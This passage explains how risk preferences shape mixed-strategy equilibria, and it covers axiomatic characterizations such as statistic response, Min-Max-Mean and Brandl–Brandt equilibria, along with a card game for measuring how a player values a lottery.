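Because Column's mixture depends on Row's risk attitude, Row can earn more money by being cautious. In the game with Top and Bottom, a risk-neutral Row earns 5 on average. If Row instead maximizes expected utility with u(x) = √x, Column plays Left with probability 0.707 in equilibrium, so Top pays 7.07 on average and Bottom still pays 5. Row plays each half of the time and earns 6.04 on average.

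Engelmann and Steiner (2006), in *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games*, worked out when this happens for expected-utility players. They label the actions so that Top is the riskier one, with a − b larger than the gap between c and d. Suppose first that both of Bottom's payoffs lie between b and a. At the q that makes a risk-neutral Row indifferent, the two actions have the same mean but Top is more spread out. A more cautious Row prefers Bottom there, so q must rise to restore indifference. They assume expected utility, but this step requires only an aversion to spreads that leave the mean unchanged. It therefore also applies to rank-dependent players with that aversion when a > d > c > b, which ensures that only one q makes Row indifferent.

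Whether a higher q brings Row more money depends on what Row is playing. A small increase in q raises Row's average payoff in proportion to p(a − b) − (1 − p)(d − c). If c > d, Left is better for Row whichever action Row takes, and caution always pays. If d > c, Left helps when Row plays Top and hurts when Row plays Bottom. Column's indifference sets (1 − p)/p equal to (f − e)/(g − h) when Column is risk-neutral, so Row gains exactly when

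(a − b)/(d − c) > (f − e)/(g − h).

The left side compares how much Column's choice matters to Row under Top and under Bottom. The right side makes the same comparison for Column. If Column isn't risk-neutral, Column's utilities replace the money payoffs.

In the following game the left side is 1.25 and the right side is 3, so caution costs Row money.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 0 | 0, 3 |
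| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 9, 0 |

Row plays Top with probability 1/4. A risk-neutral Row is indifferent between Top and Bottom at q = 0.50 and earns 5 on average. With √x utility, q rises to 0.58, Top pays 5.81 on average and Bottom 4.35, and Row earns 4.72. If we swap Column's payoffs of 3 and 1, Row plays Top with probability 3/4, q stays the same, and the risk-averse Row earns 5.45. Averaged over the two games, the risk-averse Row earns 5.08, slightly more than the risk-neutral Row's 5.

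Engelmann (2003), in *Risk Aversion Pays in the Class of 2×2 Games*, used this kind of pairing to show that risk aversion raises payoffs on average. He drew all payoffs from a uniform distribution and kept only the games without a pure equilibrium. Every game in which Column's payoffs favor one of Row's actions then has an equally likely partner in which they favor the other, and the gains from risk aversion outweigh the losses. In the hardest case, where Bottom's payoffs are not both between Top's, risk aversion still raises payoffs on average, but a moderate degree is better than an extreme one because the gain over risk neutrality approaches zero as risk aversion grows without limit.

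Engelmann and Steiner found that if all eight payoffs are drawn independently from any one distribution, risk aversion raises Row's average payoff in more than three quarters of the games with a mixed equilibrium. In some of these games, they could show this only for small degrees of risk aversion. Their count also includes games with two pure equilibria, where they assume the players use the mixed equilibrium.

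In bargaining, by contrast, the standard Nash solution gives a more risk-averse player less, because she is more afraid of ending without an agreement. Risk aversion helps in mixed equilibria only because Column changes strategy to keep Row indifferent. If Column mistook the √x player in the first game for a risk-neutral one and played Left half of the time, Row would choose Bottom and earn 5, the same as a risk-neutral Row. Engelmann calls the reasoning "a somewhat perverse argument common for mixed strategy equilibria". He and Steiner wanted to know whether evolution might favor risk aversion, so they measured money rather than utility. Their results don't imply that the risk-averse player is better off by her own preferences.

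### What an observer has to assume

Inferring Row's functional from Column's choices first requires that Row's beliefs be correct, because the indifference condition constrains what Row expects Column to do, while the observer sees only what Column does. Barry O'Neill's experiment with a repeated win-or-lose game shows that the two can differ. Brown and Rosenthal (1990) re-examined his data in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* and found strong serial correlation in the players' choices, with several players reacting to their opponents' past moves. They concluded that the players did not expect equilibrium play from their opponents, and they saw no sign of convergence with experience. In *Nash at Wimbledon*, the behavior of professional female tennis players over 150,000 serves fits the theory far better than that of subjects in comparable laboratory games, including O'Neill's. An experimenter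 can avoid part of the problem by fixing and announcing the opponent's mixture.

Inferring Row's risk attitude from Column's mixture also requires Row to be exactly indifferent. Suppose that both players in the game with payoffs 9, 1 and 4 are risk-neutral but choose by the logit rule, under which the odds of one action over another are the exponential of λ times the difference in their values. With λ = 1, Column plays Left with probability 0.44 instead of the 0.375 that exact indifference requires. An observer who assumed exact indifference and no probability weighting would infer the utility function x^0.74 and call Row risk-averse. The observer could suspect the error from Row's own choices, because Row plays Top with probability 0.62 rather than one half.

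If Column faces a population of Row players with different risk attitudes, they can't all be exactly indifferent. In that game, Column mixes only if half of the Row players choose Top. At the equilibrium q, the bolder half chooses Top, the more cautious half chooses Bottom, and only the median player is indifferent. Column's mixture therefore reveals the median Row player's risk attitude. With different payoffs for Column, it would reveal the attitude at some other point in the distribution.

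The observer must also know the payoffs as Row sees them. If the √x player in the first game receives a participation fee of 10 and adds it to every payoff, the equilibrium probability of Left falls from 0.71 to 0.54. An observer who left out the fee would infer the utility function x^0.88, which is nearly risk neutral. An observer who overlooked a player's concern for the opponent's earnings would make a similar error.

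Finally, any inference that combines several games assumes that the functional is the same in all of them. The two games that separated utility from weighting no longer do so if Row's reference point moves between them. The noise may also change. Sandomirskiy and colleagues, whose axioms imply a single preference over lotteries and a constant λ across games, note that Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber rejected a constant λ experimentally.

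## Equilibria in which players respond to a statistic of payoffs

In each of the theories so far, an author chose a functional and then looked for equilibria. Sandomirskiy and colleagues instead impose conditions on predictions, assuming nothing about preferences over lotteries, and ask which predictions satisfy them. In all the predictions that do, players rank lotteries by one functional, which is the same in every game and must belong to a narrow family.

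The conditions apply to solution concepts, which are rules that assign to every finite game at least one combination of mixed strategies, called a solution. Nash equilibrium is a solution concept, and so is the trivial rule that counts every combination as a solution. Pure Nash equilibrium isn't one, because the game with Top and Bottom from the first section has no pure Nash equilibrium.

### Conditions on predictions

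The opponents' mixtures turn each of a player's actions into a lottery. *Distribution-monotonicity* requires that, in any solution, a player not choose an action with higher probability than another action whose lottery strictly dominates it. Nash equilibrium and the logit rule satisfy this condition, but rationalizability does not. Every action in the game with Top and Bottom is rationalizable, so rationalizability allows Top with Right, even though Row gets 0 from Top against Right and 5 from Bottom. Row could choose Top there only from a mistaken belief, and distribution-monotonicity requires players to anticipate each other at least roughly. Best replies to mean minus variance also fail the condition, because that functional violates dominance.

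*Bracketing* means solving unrelated games separately. In the composite of two games, each player picks an action in both and receives the sum of the two payoffs. A solution concept permits bracketing if, whenever p solves one game and q solves the other, playing p and q independently solves the composite. Nash equilibrium permits bracketing when players maximize their expected payoffs, but not when payoffs are money and players have √x utility. For example, the participation fee of 10 in the previous section is in effect a second game in which nobody has a choice. Adding it changed Column's mixture in the game with Top and Bottom, so the solutions of the two games don't combine into a solution of the composite.

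*Anonymity* means that renaming the players only renames the solutions. Nash equilibrium satisfies it, but a solution concept in which player 1 best responds and player 2 follows the logit rule does not. The condition is mainly a convenience, because without it the theorems below still hold, except that each player may have a different response rule.

### When players respond to averages

The first theorem uses *expectation-monotonicity*, a stronger condition than distribution-monotonicity, which requires that a player never choose an action less often than another with a strictly lower expected payoff. Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that any solution concept that satisfies expectation-monotonicity and anonymity and permits bracketing is a refinement of Nash equilibrium or of logit quantal response equilibrium, counting each concept as a refinement of itself. In the logit equilibrium,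 which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, all players choose each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff), for some fixed λ ≥ 0, and they compute these expected payoffs from each other's actual mixtures.

Logit belongs to a wide family of models in which players make errors, but less often when an error would lower their payoff more. Philip Haile and colleagues criticized the family as too permissive. Bracketing rules out every member except logit, and probit, which uses normally distributed errors, illustrates why. Suppose a probit player picks the better of two sure payoffs with probability 0.841 when they differ by 1 and 0.977 when they differ by 2. The player makes two choices of the first kind and one of the second, independently. Getting both small choices right and the large one wrong earns 2 and has probability 0.016. Getting only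 the large one right also earns 2 but has probability 0.025. A probit player who considered all three choices together would choose these two plans equally often, since they earn the same. Under the logit rule, the odds of a correct choice are exp(λ) for each small choice and exp(2λ) for the large one, so the two plans are equally likely even when the choices are made separately.

We can choose between the two equilibria by adding a condition that only one of them meets. For example, if players never choose strictly dominated actions, only Nash equilibrium and its refinements remain.

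### Monotone additive statistics

If distribution-monotonicity replaces expectation-monotonicity, players must still respond to a monotone additive statistic of their payoffs, though it need not be the average. Such a statistic is a functional Φ that assigns a sure payoff c the value c, never assigns a dominated lottery a higher value than the lottery that dominates it, and satisfies Φ[X + Y] = Φ[X] + Φ[Y] whenever X and Y are independent.

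The mean has all three properties. The median is monotone but not additive. A 40 percent chance of winning 1 has median 0, but the total from two independent chances has median 1, because the probability of winning nothing is only 0.36. Of the six functionals in the first section's table, only K_a has all three properties. Mean minus variance is additive but not monotone, and the other four aren't additive. For example, the rank-dependent player in that table values an even chance of 0 or 10 at 4.35 and the total from two independent chances at 8.93, more than twice as much.

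K_a[X] = (1/a)·log E[exp(aX)] is additive because, for independent X and Y, the average of exp(a(X + Y)) is the product of two averages, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. K₀ is the mean, and at plus or minus infinity K_a becomes the lottery's maximum or minimum. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, which *Econometrica* published in 2024, proved that weighted averages of these functionals are the only monotone additive statistics:

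Φ[X] = ∫ K_a[X] dμ(a),

where μ distributes a total weight of one over the values of a, including both infinities. Each statistic corresponds to exactly one μ.

Their proof relies on adding noise. Let X pay 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0, and let Y be uniform between −0.6 and 0.4. X doesn't dominate Y, because Y exceeds 0 more often (40 percent of the time, against 33 percent for X). But if we add to each an independent coin toss that wins or loses 0.2, the first sum dominates the second. A monotone additive statistic must therefore assign X at least as high a value as Y, since the coin toss adds the same amount to both values. Mu and colleagues show that suitable noise exists whenever K_a[X] exceeds K_a[Y] for every a, including ±∞. Φ therefore depends only on the values of K_a, and additivity then forces it to be an average of them.

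### What the weights mean

The player is risk-averse if μ puts all its weight on values of a at or below zero, because Φ then never exceeds the mean, and risk-loving if all the weight is on values at or above zero. With weight on both sides of zero, the attitude depends on the lottery. For example, if Φ = ½K₁ + ½K₋₁, the player values a 1 percent chance of winning 10 at 2.70, above its mean of 0.10, but values a 99 percent chance at 7.30, below its mean of 9.90. Such a person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. Mu and colleagues show that for normally distributed payoffs, Φ equals the mean plus half the variance times the average of a under μ. This is the familiar mean-variance score, which does not conflict with dominance when payoffs are normally distributed.

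The player with weights on 1 and −1 violates the independence axiom. This player values an even chance of 0 or 10 at exactly 5. Independence therefore requires the player to be indifferent between a half chance of receiving that gamble and a half chance of receiving 5, with 0 otherwise. But the player values the first at 4.45 and the second at 2.50. Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that a statistic agrees with expected utility exactly when all its weight lies on a single finite a. The minimum violates independence because a player who looks only at the worst case prefers a sure 5 to a sure 3, but is indifferent once each is mixed with the same chance of 0. The maximum violates it for a similar reason.

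### Best responses and logit responses

Sandomirskiy and colleagues' second theorem shows that every solution concept that satisfies distribution-monotonicity and anonymity and permits bracketing is a refinement of a *statistic response equilibrium*, in which players respond to a statistic Φ of each action's payoff lottery. In the best-response version, Nash_Φ, players give positive probability only to actions with the highest Φ. In the logit version, they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(λΦ). The proof builds games in which choices reveal the value of Φ for any lottery.

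If Row and Column are the players with weights on 1 and −1, the game with Top and Bottom has the same best-response equilibrium as it does between risk-neutral players, because Row values an even chance of 10 at 5. Someone who observed only this game would see no sign of an unusual risk attitude. If Bottom pays 3 instead of 5, however, Column plays Left with probability 0.018 in equilibrium, compared with 0.30 if Row were risk-neutral.

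In the logit version, Row's risk attitude also affects Row's own mixture. If both players have K_a with a = −0.1, then in the original game with λ = 1, Row plays Top with probability 0.46 and Column plays Left with probability 0.61, compared with 0.50 and 0.62 under best responses. Because Φ is a certainty equivalent, the logit rule here compares sums of money. An earlier model by Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Palfrey applies the rule to expected utilities, so it doesn't permit bracketing.

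### When an equilibrium exists

The logit version has an equilibrium in every game. The best-response version has one in every game if and only if μ puts no weight on the minimum or the maximum. Under that condition, Φ changes continuously with the opponents' mixtures, so the usual fixed-point argument applies. If μ does put weight on either extreme, Φ can jump when an opponent's action goes from probability zero to a tiny positive probability, because that action may introduce a new worst or best payoff.

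Sandomirskiy and colleagues show the failure in a variant of matching pennies. If the total weight on the minimum and maximum is one half, the payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | −2, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let Φ be half the minimum payoff plus half the mean, and let q be the probability that Column plays Left. When q is strictly between 0 and 1, Top is worth 1.5q and Bottom is worth −0.5 − 1.5q, so Row strictly prefers Top, however small q is. Column then wants to play Right for certain. But if Column does so, Bottom gives Row 1 and Top gives 0, so Row switches to Bottom, Column switches to Left, and Row returns to Top. No mixture can stop this cycle, because Row is never indifferent between Top and Bottom.

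In the logit version, every action has positive probability, so the minimum and maximum are always the lowest and highest entries in an action's row and don't jump as the probabilities change. With λ = 1 and the same Φ for both players, Row plays Top with probability 0.85 and Column plays Left with probability 0.41.

### Min-Max-Mean equilibria

Since μ can be any distribution of weights, the theory has infinitely many parameters. Sandomirskiy and colleagues reduce them to three with a condition called *scale-invariance*, which requires that if uniform mixing by all players solves a game, it still does so after all payoffs shrink by the same factor. A player who evaluates payoffs by K_a with a = −0.1 violates this condition. She is indifferent between an even chance of 0 or 10 and a sure 3.80, but at half the stakes she prefers the gamble, which she values at 2.19, to the sure 1.90.

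The third theorem adds scale-invariance to the conditions of the second, together with the requirement that every action has positive probability. The result is a refinement of *Min-Max-Mean equilibrium*, in which players choose each action with probability proportional to

exp(λ₁ × minimum + λ₂ × mean + λ₃ × maximum).

When all payoffs are halved, K_a becomes half the original value of K_{a/2}. Halving the payoffs therefore moves the weight on each a to a/2, and only the weights on a = 0 and a = ±∞ do not move.

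The family can produce the Allais choices, as a version with small prizes shows.

| Option | Payoffs | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for certain | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| b | 11 (10%), 10 (89%), 0 (1%) | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| c | 10 (11%), 0 (89%) | 0 | 1.1 | 10 |
| d | 11 (10%), 0 (90%) | 0 | 1.1 | 11 |

The two options in each pair have equal means. Option a beats b when the weight on the minimum is more than a tenth of the weight on the maximum, and d beats c whenever the maximum has any weight. The sure 10 is attractive because it excludes 0, but neither option in the second pair has this advantage, since both can pay 0.

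This explanation is crude because the minimum doesn't depend on how likely the worst prize is. A one-in-a-million chance of 0 would lower the minimum by 10, just as a 1 percent chance does. The explanation also requires the minimum or maximum to differ between options. If every option carries some chance of the best and the worst prize, Min-Max-Mean players rank the options by their means, so they show neither the Allais pattern nor the reversed pattern that Blavatskyy and colleagues reported.

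A second example from Sandomirskiy and colleagues has three lotteries, each with three equally likely payoffs.

| Lottery | Payoffs | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 5, 5, 18 | 5 | 9.33 | 18 |
| Wide | 0, 10, 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Every risk-averse expected-utility player strictly prefers Safe, and every risk-seeking one strictly prefers Wide. A player who puts equal weights on the minimum and maximum chooses Middle if the mean gets less than about 69 percent of the total weight. This player looks risk-loving when choosing Middle over Safe and risk-averse when choosing Middle over Wide. An expected-utility player could also choose Middle, but only if their utility function is neither concave nor convex.

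Min-Max-Mean preferences may also describe a player who doesn't fully trust her own predictions. Suppose she forecasts her opponents' play but thinks that, with probability ε, they will do something else. For that case, she considers the behavior that would harm her most and the behavior that would favor her most, and gives them weights α and 1 − α. Her evaluation then has the Min-Max-Mean form, with ε = (λ₁ + λ₃)/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) and α = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₃). If the three parameters are 1, 2 and 1, she gives her forecast a probability of one half and is neither optimistic nor pessimistic about the rest. When α is high, economists call this attitude to unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. K_a with negative a can be interpreted similarly when payoffs are utilities instead of money.

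### How much the conditions demand

Sandomirskiy and colleagues regard bracketing as a richness condition on the set of predictions. The analyst's predictions must include the case in which players treat unrelated games separately, but players don't have to do so. The condition also has no direct implications for most games, since few are exact sums of two others. This description is fair for Nash equilibrium, which allows a player in two simultaneous games of matching pennies to always make the same choice in both. In ordinary logit equilibrium, however, the condition also describes how players behave, because every logit equilibrium of a composite game consists of independent play in its parts.

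Bracketing can also be defended as good decision-making. Suppose a firm has two employees who decide separately. One has K_a with a = −0.1 and trades an even chance of 0 or 10, worth 3.80 to her, for a sure 4. The other has a = 0.1 and gives up a sure 6 for an independent gamble of the same kind, which he values at 6.20. The firm now holds 4 plus a gamble, but the opposite choices would have left it with 6 plus a gamble. Mu and colleagues proved that two people with continuous preferences who like more money avoid such dominated combinations, in all pairs of independent choices, exactly when the same monotone additive statistic represents both their preferences. The result also covers one person who makes two decisions separately. This is an argument about how people should decide, and it doesn't apply to a person who considers all her decisions together, since she can avoid dominated combinations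 without such a statistic.

Requiring payoffs to add across games is more restrictive. If payoffs are money, this rules out wealth effects, so a player who takes more risk after receiving 10 doesn't fit. Treating the payoffs as utilities only partly solves the problem, because the utilities of expected-utility theory are not generally additive either. Sandomirskiy and colleagues therefore construct a different scale. They assume that a player's ranking of two outcomes stays the same when the same third outcome, from an unrelated interaction, is added to both. Under this and some technical assumptions, there is a utility scale, unique up to the choice of unit, on which the value of two outcomes together is the sum of their values. The assumption excludes goods that complement each other, such as a left shoe from one game and a right shoe from another. If the outcomes are amounts of money that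 a player pools, the scale is linear in money, so √x utility is still excluded.

The theorems derive, rather than assume, that each player uses one statistic and one λ in all games. This makes the theory testable, since a statistic estimated in one game must predict behavior in others, but it rules out reference points that change between games. Anonymity also implies that all players use the same statistic, which is hard to believe of real people, but the theory loses little without it.

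Equilibrium predictions also violate *strategic invariance* when players respond to a statistic other than the mean. Under this property, which Nash equilibrium has with expected payoffs, predictions don't change when a player receives a bonus that depends only on the opponents' actions. Suppose Column plays Left and Right with equal probability. Top pays Row 2 against Left and 0 against Right, while Bottom always pays 1, so a cautious Row prefers Bottom. If Row receives a bonus of 1 whenever Column plays Right, Top pays 2 or 1 and Bottom pays 1 or 2. Row is now indifferent because the two lotteries are identical. Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that adding strategic invariance to the conditions of the second theorem restores expectation-monotonicity, and with it Nash and ordinary logit equilibrium. Designers of auctions and other mechanisms use such bonuses on the assumption that they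 don't change incentives, but they can when players respond to a statistic other than the mean.

### Brandl and Brandt's characterization of Nash equilibrium

A different set of conditions leads to Nash equilibrium alone. Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, published the next year as *An axiomatic characterization of Nash equilibrium*, use three axioms:

- Rationality: players give positive probability to any action that strictly dominates all their others.
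- Consequentialism: if a game contains two copies of an action, a player may divide probability between them in any way, and deleting one copy changes nothing else.
- Consistency: a strategy combination that solves two games with the same actions also solves every weighted average of the two.

The only solution concept that satisfies all three axioms and assigns at least one solution to every game is the set of all Nash equilibria. Schroeder (2024), in *A note on Brandl and Brandt’s axiomatic characterization of Nash equilibrium*, objected that some concepts satisfy the axioms but select no equilibrium in certain games. The theorem excludes these concepts by requiring a solution in every game, and Brandl and Brandt themselves give an example showing that this requirement is necessary. They also proved that concepts that nearly satisfy the axioms yield approximate Nash equilibria if payoffs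 are on a common scale and relabeling actions only relabels the solutions.

Consistency implicitly assumes expected utility, although none of the axioms is stated in terms of it. Suppose Row evaluates lotteries by K_a with a = −0.1. In one game, Top pays Row 10 against Left and 0 against Right. In a second game, these two payoffs are swapped. Bottom pays 4 in both games, and Column always gets 0 and mixes evenly. Top is worth 3.80 to Row, so Row plays Bottom in each game. Consistency then requires that Row can also play Bottom in the average of the two games, but there Top pays a sure 5, so Row has to play Top. Brandl and Brandt motivate consistency with a coin toss that decides which game the players are in after they have chosen. But with a real coin toss, Top would still yield 10 or 0 with equal chance, and Row would still prefer Bottom. The conflict arises only because averaging the payoff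 tables replaces this lottery with its mean. Among statistic response equilibria, only Nash and ordinary logit equilibrium satisfy consistency.

Consequentialism excludes the logit rule. If Top and Bottom are equally good, a logit player chooses each half of the time, but adding a second copy of Top raises the total probability of Top to two thirds. All best-response versions satisfy consequentialism, whatever statistic they use. The three axioms together also exclude every proper refinement of Nash equilibrium, whereas bracketing and monotonicity alone allow some.

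Neither set of conditions contains the other. When players randomize independently, consistency and consequentialism do not imply bracketing. In a footnote to *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, which extends the approach to players who receive correlated recommendations, Brandl (2026) states that they do, but the July 2026 version of *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* gives a counterexample. The rule that accepts any action within 1 of the highest expected payoff satisfies both axioms, but an action that falls short by 1 in each of two games falls short by 2 in their composite, so the rule doesn't permit bracketing. The two axioms guarantee only that independent play solves the composite game with all payoffs halved.

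## A card game that measures how a player values any lottery

Together, the conditions in the previous section imply that players respond to a statistic, although none of them refers to one. To prove this, Sandomirskiy and colleagues build test games, in which a player's choices reveal how she values a payoff chosen by the analyst. The most important is a card game, which lets the analyst recover the value of a lottery while assuming nothing about the players' risk attitudes except that they respect dominance.

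### Choosing between x and nothing

In the simplest test game, Row chooses between a sure x and a sure 0, and the other players each have only one action. Suppose predictions satisfy bracketing and expectation-monotonicity, so that Row never chooses an action less often than one with a lower average payoff. Row's behavior at x = 1 then determines whether Row best responds or makes logit errors in every other game.

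If Row never takes the 0, Row must best respond in every game. Suppose that in some other game Row sometimes chose an action A whose average payoff is 0.3 below that of B. We can combine four copies of that game with the test game. By bracketing, Row sometimes chooses A four times and takes the 1, but never chooses B four times and takes the 0. The second plan earns 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2 more on average, so never choosing it while sometimes choosing the first violates expectation-monotonicity.

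If Row sometimes takes the 0, the same method shows that every action in every game has positive probability and that equally good actions are equally likely. Suppose Row takes the 1 four times as often as the 0, but in another game chooses B 1.5 times as often as an equally good A. Over four copies of that game, Row is about 5.1 times as likely to choose B every time as to choose A every time. Row is then more likely to combine four Bs with the 0 than four As with the 1, although the combination with the 0 earns 1 less.

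Now combine the test games for x, y and x + y. Row earns x + y by taking the first two prizes and refusing the third, or by taking only the third, so these two plans must be equally likely. Write R(x) for the odds that Row takes x rather than 0. Dividing the probability of each plan by the probability of refusing all three prizes turns this into

R(x) · R(y) = R(x + y).

Let f(x) be the logarithm of R(x). Taking logarithms of both sides gives f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), which is Cauchy's functional equation. Its only monotone solutions are f(x) = λx, and f is monotone because Row takes larger prizes at least as often as smaller ones. The odds are therefore exp(λx), as in the logit rule. One game is enough to determine λ. If Row takes 1 over 0 with odds of 4 to 1, then λ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and the odds must be 16 to 1 when x = 2 and 2 to 1 when x = 1/2.

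The rule carries over to any other game. Suppose B earns d more on average than A, and we combine that game with the test game for d. Choosing B and refusing d earns as much on average as choosing A and taking d, so the two plans are equally likely. The odds of choosing B over A therefore equal the odds of taking d over nothing.

R. Duncan Luce had derived logit choice in 1959 from a different condition, that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. This condition is hard to transfer to games because giving Row a third action can change how Column plays, and so change the odds that Row chooses the first action over the second.

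The argument with three prizes comes from work on individual choice. In *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2023) require only that the predicted probabilities for one decision stay the same when the analyst adds an unrelated decision. Choices may still be correlated, so a rideshare driver who prefers short trips on the first ride may also prefer them on the second. Together with monotonicity and continuity, this condition implies that choice probabilities are averages of logit rules with different coefficients. One test game then no longer determines behavior. If half of a population takes 1 over 0 with probability 0.65 and the other half with probability 0.95, the average is 0.80, which again gives odds of 4 to 1. But at x = 2 the average is 0.89, while a single λ would give 0.94. For games, Sandomirskiy and colleagues conjecture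 that a bracketing condition without independence would allow only mixtures of this kind.

### Why the opponent has to supply the lottery

Choices between sure sums can reveal λ but not a risk attitude, because every functional gives a sure x a certainty equivalent of x. To measure a risk attitude, Row must choose between a lottery and a sure sum. The cells of a payoff table contain only definite payoffs, so the lottery must come from Column's randomization, and Column randomizes only if the solution concept predicts it. In most two-by-two games, Column's mixture depends on Row's functional, which is what we want to measure. We therefore need a game in which we know Column's mixture in advance, whatever the two players' risk attitudes.

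Sandomirskiy and colleagues construct such a game. Row has m cards, each with a sum of money on it, and lays them face down in any order. Column picks a position and pays Row the sum on that card. Without knowing Column's pick, Row also chooses between Keep and Trade. Under Keep, Row keeps the payment. Under Trade, Row receives a fixed sum r plus a small fraction ε of the payment, and burns the rest. Column pays the full sum on the card in either case, and so wants to pick a low one.

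With two cards, 0 and 10, the payoffs are:

| | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep, 0 first** | 0, 0 | 10, −10 |
| **Keep, 10 first** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| **Trade, 0 first** | r, 0 | r + 10ε, −10 |
| **Trade, 10 first** | r + 10ε, −10 | r, 0 |

### Why Column picks at random

A combination of strategies is an *ordinal-Nash* equilibrium if no player ever uses an action whose lottery is strictly dominated by that of another action. This condition is much weaker than Nash equilibrium because it doesn't restrict how players compare lotteries when neither dominates. Column must still pick every position equally often in any such equilibrium.

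Suppose Column picked the first position 60 percent of the time. If Row keeps the payment, putting the 10 first gives a 60 percent chance of 10, which dominates the 40 percent chance from putting it second. If Row trades, putting the 10 first is also better, because it makes the extra 10ε more likely. Row would therefore always put the 10 first. The first position would then cost Column 10 for certain and the second would cost nothing, so Column would never pick the first. The same contradiction arises whenever Column favors either position, so Column must pick each half of the time.

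The same reasoning works for any number of cards that aren't all alike. If Column picks position s more often than position t, Row never puts a lower card at s than at t, since swapping the two cards would give Row a dominating lottery. If Column's choice isn't uniform, some such s and t hold different cards in at least one order that Row uses. Column then sometimes pays more at s than at t and never pays less, so Column should avoid s.

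The fraction ε has to be positive so that Row cares about the order of the cards even when trading. Sandomirskiy and colleagues point out that, with ε = 0 and r above the highest card, Row can trade and leave the cards in any fixed order while Column always picks the lowest. The measurement can also fail at lower values of r. Let r = 10 and ε = 0, and suppose Column always picks the first position. Half of the time, Row puts the 10 first and keeps the payment, and the other half, Row puts the 0 first and trades. Row gets 10 either way, and Column would pay 10 half of the time whichever position it picked, so this is a Nash equilibrium. An observer who assumed that Row faced an even chance of 0 or 10 would conclude that Row values that gamble at 10. With any positive ε, Row prefers to put the 10 first when trading too, so this equilibrium no longer exists.

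### Reading off the certainty equivalent

Since Column picks uniformly, Keep gives Row a lottery over the cards with equal chances, and Trade gives nearly a sure r. The highest r at which Row still keeps the payment is therefore close to the certainty equivalent. If X is the lottery and Φ is a monotone additive statistic, Row keeps the payment as long as Φ[X] is at least r + Φ[εX]. The threshold is Φ[X] − Φ[εX], which approaches Φ[X] as ε shrinks. For the cards 0 and 10, the thresholds are:

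| Row's functional | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.50 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| K_a with a = −0.1 | 3.31 | 3.75 | 3.80 |

Sandomirskiy and colleagues define Φ[X] as the limit of these thresholds, where a threshold is the highest r at which some solution of the game gives Keep a positive probability. They prove from bracketing and distribution-monotonicity that the limit exists and that Φ is monotone and additive, so the theorem doesn't need to assume that Row has a functional.

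The proof of additivity combines three card games. The first has a deck for X, the second a deck for an independent lottery Y, and the third a deck for their sum. Suppose Row always trades the first deck for r and the second for s, and is offered t for the third, where t is slightly above r + s. Keeping the first two decks and trading the third gives X + Y + t, apart from small terms in ε. Trading the first two and keeping the third gives X + Y + r + s, which is worse by t − r − s, with the small terms distributed identically. Row never chooses the better plan, so by distribution-monotonicity Row never chooses the worse one either. Since Row always trades the first two decks, Row must never keep the third. X + Y is therefore worth no more than the values of X and Y added together, and a similar argument shows that it is worth no less.

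The rank-dependent player from the first section's table values the cards 0 and 10 at 4.35. The sum of two such gambles is a deck with the cards 0, 10, 10 and 20, which this player values at 8.93. If ε is very small, this Row gives up each two-card deck for 4.40 and refuses to give up the four-card deck for 8.90. Keeping both two-card decks and giving up the four-card deck would have earned the same lottery plus an extra 0.10. So the card game can measure functionals that violate the theory's conditions, and the measured values show the violation.

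### Multiplying the cards by ten

The deck with cards 0 and 10 can't distinguish K_a with a = −0.1 from a weighted average that puts 0.24 on the minimum and 0.76 on the mean, because both give 3.80. The deck with four cards can't separate them either, because both are additive. But if we multiply the values of the two cards by ten, the weighted average rises tenfold to 38, while K_a rises only to 6.93.

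| Row's functional | Cards 0, 10 | Cards 0, 100 | Cards 0, 10, 10, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.00 | 50.0 | 10.00 |
| K_a with a = −0.1 | 3.80 | 6.93 | 7.60 |
| 0.24 × minimum + 0.76 × mean | 3.80 | 38.0 | 7.60 |
| Rank-dependent utility, linear u | 4.35 | 43.5 | 8.93 |
| Expected utility with u(x) = √x | 2.50 | 25.0 | 7.29 |

The last column is twice the first only for the first three functionals, because only they are additive. Only K_a in the table fails the scaling test. Neither test therefore implies the other. A player who respects dominance and passes both tests must respond to an average of the minimum, the mean and the maximum.

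As the previous section explained, changing the stakes moves every weight in μ except those on zero and the two infinities. Any distribution with weight elsewhere therefore changes, so a single scale factor of one half is enough for the proof, provided that the test covers every lottery.

The test can mislead if it uses only one lottery. The player from the previous section with equal weights on K₁ and K₋₁ values the cards 0 and 10 at 5 and the cards 0 and 100 at 50, just as a risk-neutral player would. But the same player values 99 cards of 0 and one of 10 at 2.70, and multiplying the cards by ten raises that value to 47.70.

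Very small and very large stakes reveal different parts of μ. As the stakes shrink, every K_a with a finite a behaves like the mean, so any remaining risk attitude must come from weight on the minimum or the maximum. As the stakes grow, K_a approaches the minimum for negative a and the maximum for positive a. Suppose a share p of the cards is high and the rest are 0. At very high stakes, Row's value as a fraction of the high card approaches the total weight on positive a plus p times the weight on a = 0. We can therefore calculate both weights from Row's values for two decks with different p.

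### Players who make mistakes

A logit player keeps the payment with positive probability at every r, so the highest such r is infinite and the definition above fails. For such players, Sandomirskiy and colleagues use a simpler game with no shuffling and no ε. Row chooses between a sure r and whatever card Column picks, and Column gets 0 in every case. A logit Column chooses equally good actions equally often, so it picks uniformly, whereas a best-responding Column could pick the same card every time.

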